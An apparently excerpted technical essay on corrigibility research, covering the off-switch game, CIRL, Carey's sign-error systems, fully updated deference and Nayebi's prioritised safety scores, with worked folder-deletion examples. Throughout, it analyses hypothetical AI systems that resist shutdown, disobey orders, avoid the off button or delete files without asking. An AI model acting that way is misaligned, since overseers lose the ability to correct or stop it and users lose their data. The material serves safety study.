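The assistant is now 99.95% certain that the risk is 0.5%. That is below the 1% threshold for asking, so it keeps deleting without asking, although 5% of its deletions did harm. More data of the same kind would make it even more certain. If the developer had also included 5% as a possible risk, with a starting probability of only 1%, the same outcomes would have raised that probability to 96%.

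The calculation compares the hypotheses only with each other, so it can't detect that all of them are bad. A calibration test can, because it compares their predictions with outcomes. If the predicted risk is 0.5%, an average of 0.5 deletions in every 100 should be harmful, and five or more would be harmful by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 sets of 100. The test works only if someone records what happened after deletions that the assistant made on its own.

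### Missing features and extra ones

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns from a person's orders and may disobey them. In the simulations, the robot has 10 possible actions in each round, each described by 10 numerical features. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from the orders. The person makes mistakes, but is 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth 2 points less.

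The researchers measure what the robot adds by thinking for itself:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action})-R(\text{action ordered})\big]$$

This is the regret of always obeying minus the regret of the robot. If the robot's model is correct, the best policy is to average over the weights that remain plausible and take the action that scores highest. Milli and colleagues prove that this policy never does worse than obedience on average, since obeying is one of the robot's options. Blind obedience is optimal only if the person never errs. The less reliable the person, the more the robot eventually gains, though the robot also takes longer to learn the weights.

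The result changes when the robot's list of features is wrong. Suppose a user can keep a folder, compress it or delete it:

| Option | Space saved | Contents kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 1 |
| Compress | 1 | 1 |
| Delete | 2 | 0 |

An assistant that knows only about space can't make sense of an order to compress the folder, because deleting is best if the user likes saving space and keeping is best if she dislikes it. If it has learned from earlier orders that she likes saving space, it will treat the order as a slip and delete the folder. An assistant that also knew about contents could make sense of the order by giving space a weight of 1 and contents a weight of 2, since compressing would then score 3 and the other options 2 each.

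In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeys. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, because each additional weight gives the robot another way to explain an order as deliberate. These robots still ended up with the full gain from autonomy. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features. But they tested missing and extra features separately, so the results don't show whether irrelevant features would protect a robot that also lacks a relevant one.

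They also propose a check for missing features, for a robot that uses the single set of weights under which the person's orders are most probable. After seeing just one order, such a robot should almost always agree with it, since some set of weights nearly always makes that order the best choice. The robot obeys the first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if it had seen only that order. If it disagrees too often, it is probably missing features, so it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

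Ten orders are enough when the missing features matter in every round, as they did here. A model that fails to explain one order in ten would pass all ten comparisons 35% of the time, and a model that fails on one in a thousand would pass 99% of the time. If a folder's contents matter only when it holds tax records, a short trial will probably not include such a folder.

Low ranking agreement gives some warning that the model is missing a feature, because the robot's preferred action will often differ from the one the person orders. But a careless person produces the same disagreement. A fitted model can also compensate for a missing feature by treating the person as more error-prone, which can keep its average predictions fairly well calibrated. A better test is to give the person the same choice twice, because careless mistakes vary, whereas a preference missing from the model will produce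 the same apparent mistake both times.

### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers programming errors in the reward itself. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game.

In one of Carey's scenarios, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the user knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of systems, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the system values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so a faulty system takes the risky action whatever the user orders and whatever it has learned about θ.

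Once the system has begun the risky action, the user can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. A working system has good reason to obey, but a faulty one continues because it values continuing at either 2 or 54. The faulty system is still uncertain about θ, as the theory of deference recommends, but its error makes that uncertainty irrelevant to its decision because both values exceed 0.

Carey then considers a system hard-coded to shut down when told to. Suppose the user always orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the system starts the risky one.

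| Case | Probability | System decides whether to shut down | Hard-coded shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working system | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Sign error, θ = 0 | 5% | 2 | 0 |
| Sign error, θ = 1 | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Average | | −1.5 | 0.9 |

Users would be better off without the system that decides for itself, however well they choose their orders. Even if they order the risky action whenever it is the right one, the average is −1.05.

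Developers could find this error with a single comparison if they tested a user whose θ is 1. The faulty reward then ranks the risky action above the safe one, while the user ranks them the other way round, so checking ranking agreement would reveal the error. For a user whose θ is 0, the correct and faulty rewards give identical numbers, so no test could tell them apart. Checking calibration would also help. Carey's systems are designed on the assumption that people give a random order less than 1% of the time. A faulty system has to classify every order to take the safe action as one of these rare mistakes, and a monitor that counted them would soon find far more than the assumed rate allows.

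Hard-coding obedience can also fail when the system can reach its goal by a route on which the user never gets the chance to order a shutdown. A faulty system that predicts it would have to obey will take that route. Carey tries to remove this incentive by changing the reward for shutting down. A large reward makes even working systems shut down, so nothing gets done. A reward equal to what the system expects from carrying on leaves it nearly indifferent, so it will accept the button if avoiding it involves a small loss and avoid it if there is a small gain, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware.

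The check for missing features does not catch errors in how the assistant records the user's actions. Suppose the assistant's software records "archive" and "delete" as the same action, "remove", and always carries it out by deleting. The user orders the assistant to archive one folder after another. The assistant correctly predicts "remove" every time, passes the check, and then deletes her folders. Ranking agreement and calibration are perfect if a developer computes them from the assistant's records. Only regret can reveal the error, and only if someone measures it by looking at what happened to the folders.

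### When there is nothing left to learn

Even a system without bugs may stop deferring to humans once it has learned all it can about their values. AI safety researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

Suppose a system has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely goals. Pursuing the right one is worth 100 and pursuing the wrong one is worth nothing, so acting on a guess is worth 50 on average. If the system lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves and achieve 70. If these are its only options, it should accept being switched off. But it may also be able to stay on, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If this is worth nearly 100, the system has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain, even though its uncertainty was supposed to make it defer.

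The original off-switch game leaves out this option because it lasts only one round. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, extend it to 100 rounds with two possible actions. In their example, the system proposes an action worth −1, and the user tells it to shut down. It has learned that this action is bad, but it could try the other one in the remaining 99 rounds. If that action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, and the system takes it only with approval, staying on is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5. Shutting down is worth 0, so the system stays on. Freedman and Gleave repair this case by letting the user say "wait" as well as "shut down". A user who still chooses shutdown then reveals that the other action isn't worth trying either.

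The main reply to the argument is that a system with a correct model would be right by the time it stopped deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell thinks a system becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave the true goal zero probability, which they shouldn't do. Even if they leave out the true goal, they may include one so close to it that people get 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than people could achieve unaided. Russell adds that staying on to observe is also an action people might object to, so an uncertain system should ask permission for that too.

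Yudkowsky answers that a system stops exploring well before it is certain, at the point where it no longer expects further evidence to be worth collecting. He believes that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would by then have settled on goals far from human values. If the rule happened to be right, the system would need no correction, which is different from accepting correction. If someone had left out a line of code, the system wouldn't let them add it.

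Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree about whether a system could end up with a wrong model that it can't correct. Russell's 99.9% figure is sound as a claim about regret. But designers can't observe regret under the true reward, only how well a model fits, and a close fit doesn't guarantee low regret, as the single wrong spot in Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward showed. Russell's reply therefore shows what a good enough model would achieve, but gives designers no way to know whether they have one.

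Tests on people's choices may not help either. In an example from Freedman and Gleave, an assistant is convinced that a user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it decides that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes. This assistant can predict her requests perfectly, so its forecasts are calibrated and its ranking of what she will say is correct, yet it serves her the wrong flavour every time. Someone who thinks she means what she says will count this as regret, but the assistant won't. A developer would need other evidence, such as which flavour she finishes when she serves herself.

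### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Deference can also fail when the machine's model of human values is right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* assumes that a person and an AI assistant have the same goals and the person is perfectly rational, but each has information the other lacks.

In its simplest example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code at once or wait for her approval. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

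| Her computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, its waiting gives her no information about the code. With version 1.0, approving is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, approving is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. Refusing is worth 0, so the average over both versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

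The best policy without messages is to run old code immediately and wait only with new code. Old code is then worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With new code, she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, so always waiting has a regret of 0.75. The policy works partly because she can infer that the code is new when the assistant waits.

Giving the user more information does not necessarily make the assistant wait more often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits when the user can see only the first digit of her version number, and the average value is 1. When she can see the whole number, always waiting would raise the average to 1.17, but the assistant can achieve 1.33 by running one of the two types of code without asking. Allowing the assistant to send more messages can also make it wait less.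 The paper constructs games in which adding one possible message changes the assistant from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

If the user and the assistant coordinate perfectly, more information never lowers the average value. But more information can lower it if the user draws no conclusions from the fact that the assistant is asking, which is probably more realistic. The assistant might then do better by giving her less information.

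An assistant that can communicate completely does not need to act alone. If it tells the user which code it has and then waits, she approves exactly the two good combinations, and the average is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This is better than the 1.75 from acting alone, and much safer if the assistant is wrong about the values. Suppose old code on version 2.0 destroys the files, so its true value is −20 rather than −1. If the user knows this, an assistant that reports the code and waits still averages 2, while one that runs old code without asking averages −3.

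In the original example, none of the three criteria would show a developer that the assistant has stopped deferring. Its reward is correct and its beliefs are calibrated. Its regret is zero because it doesn't always wait. A developer who cares about deference for its own sake has to count how often the assistant acts alone in trials where it knows something the user doesn't.

### Ranking deference above the task

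An alternative is to make deference a requirement in its own right instead of hoping that it will follow from uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving a system five separate scores, in this order of priority:

1. Deference, which is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
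3. Telling the truth.
4. Caution, with a penalty for actions that close off future options.
5. The ordinary task reward.

The system maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that lower priorities can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose task rewards lie between −100 and 100, any breach of caution carries the full penalty of 1, and the weights are 600, 400, 300, 250 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference part of the sum by 2 × 600 = 1,200. Acting could raise the truth, caution and task parts by at most 2 × 300 + 250 + 2 × 100 = 1,050 in total. The system therefore waits even if its task reward has a sign error or leaves out half of what the user cares about.

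Nayebi proves that in a single round, the optimal system always waits when it can, leaves the switch alone, makes only true statements and avoids unnecessary impact. This holds regardless of what the user and the system each know and how often the user errs. Among the messages that meet these conditions, the system picks the one that best serves the task. In the file-deletion example, it could therefore report the type of code and get the full 2 points.

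The exact result assumes that the five scores are correct. If developers have to learn them from data, Nayebi limits the probability that the system breaks one of the rules:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)$$

Here ε_plan is how far the system falls short of its best plan, ε_model is the error in the weighted sum, and the Δs are the margins by which deference, truth and caution win. With the weights above, the margins are 150, 150 and 50. Even with perfect planning, the limit reaches 100% once ε_model is 7.5. Because deference has a weight of 600, an error of 0.0125 in its score is enough to make ε_model that large. Larger weights widen the margins but also magnify the errors.

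The abstract describes the requirement as a small mean-squared error, but the theorems need a limit on the largest error in any situation. A deference score that is wrong by 1 in one situation in a million has a tiny mean-squared error but provides no guarantee. Misspecification is still a problem, but it has moved from the task reward to the deference score. This is progress, since waiting for approval is much easier to define than what people value.

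Ranking agreement is the natural test here. In every situation, the learned sum must rank waiting above acting by more than the margin for error, but the size of the gap beyond that doesn't matter. A developer should look for the situations where acting alone appears most beneficial, because ranking acting above waiting in even one of them matters more than high average accuracy. Testing for regret on the task reward could be misleading, since it would penalise the system for waiting whenever its own judgement was better than the user's.

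The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. The margin for waiting now has to exceed everything the system might gain in later rounds by acting at once. Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights can't achieve this if the system values a reward in the next round at half or more of the same reward now. For the caution score, the limit is at most a third. At a third, a reward five rounds ahead counts for 0.4% of its value, so the theorem covers only very short-sighted systems. For other systems, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards, but clipping every round to the same range would also limit the gain from waiting, so it wouldn't restore the margin.

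Deference alone doesn't ensure a good result either. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the user approves everything, so a perfectly deferential system produces −2 every time. To rule this out, Nayebi relies on a theorem from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). It shows that a system does no harm on average if it shuts down when told to, the user tells it to whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and stopping is safe. The second condition, called *vigilance*, is hard to meet for someone who answers fifty requests a day. The theorem also sets no limit on regret, since a user who refuses everything counts as vigilant but gets nothing from the system.

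### What a strict rule loses

Whether always waiting helps or hurts depends on how good the system's own judgement would have been. In the folder example, asking about every folder scores 0.5 points per folder less than the selective assistant, but 4 more than the overconfident one. A developer who can't tell which assistant she has should therefore prefer always asking if the chance that it is the overconfident one is more than one in nine.

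The rule looks worse if questions take more of the user's time or the user is less reliable. If each question takes 6 units of the user's time instead of 1, asking every time averages 3.5. If questions still take 1 unit but the user is wrong 40% of the time, it averages 2.7. Never asking would average 4.5 in both cases. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks before picking up each mug, and call it practically useless. They prefer a robot that asks only when it is truly unsure, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. Misspecification can undermine that calibration, so a strict rule makes most sense for actions where a confident mistake would do serious harm.

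### Relying on one small part

Carey wants a guarantee that depends on far fewer assumptions being correct. The shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module whose code people can rigorously verify, and it should work even if the reward, the starting beliefs or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system should have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove or ignore it.

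Nayebi's system is designed to ask before acting, whereas Carey's module only stops a system once someone has noticed a problem. But its guarantees depend on five scores being accurate in every situation and on a planner that nearly maximises their sum. Such a system is also hard to check from the outside. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. In a version published in 2026, Nayebi suggests adding a penalty for any change to the system's own values and weights, to discourage such changes in advance.

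Each proposal partly makes up for what the other lacks. Carey's module includes no way to stop a system from avoiding the button, but Nayebi's second score gives the system a reason not to avoid it. If that score is wrong, perhaps because the system doesn't recognise that cutting a cable disables the switch, a verified override may still work as long as the system hasn't cut the cable.

In the folder example, a developer could put the small part in the storage service. If the service blocks permanent deletion until the user clicks to confirm, an assistant with a sign error or a missing feature can't delete a folder on its own, however confident it is. The service has to detect permanent deletions, including indirect ones such as overwriting every file with a blank page, but it doesn't have to estimate what a folder is worth.
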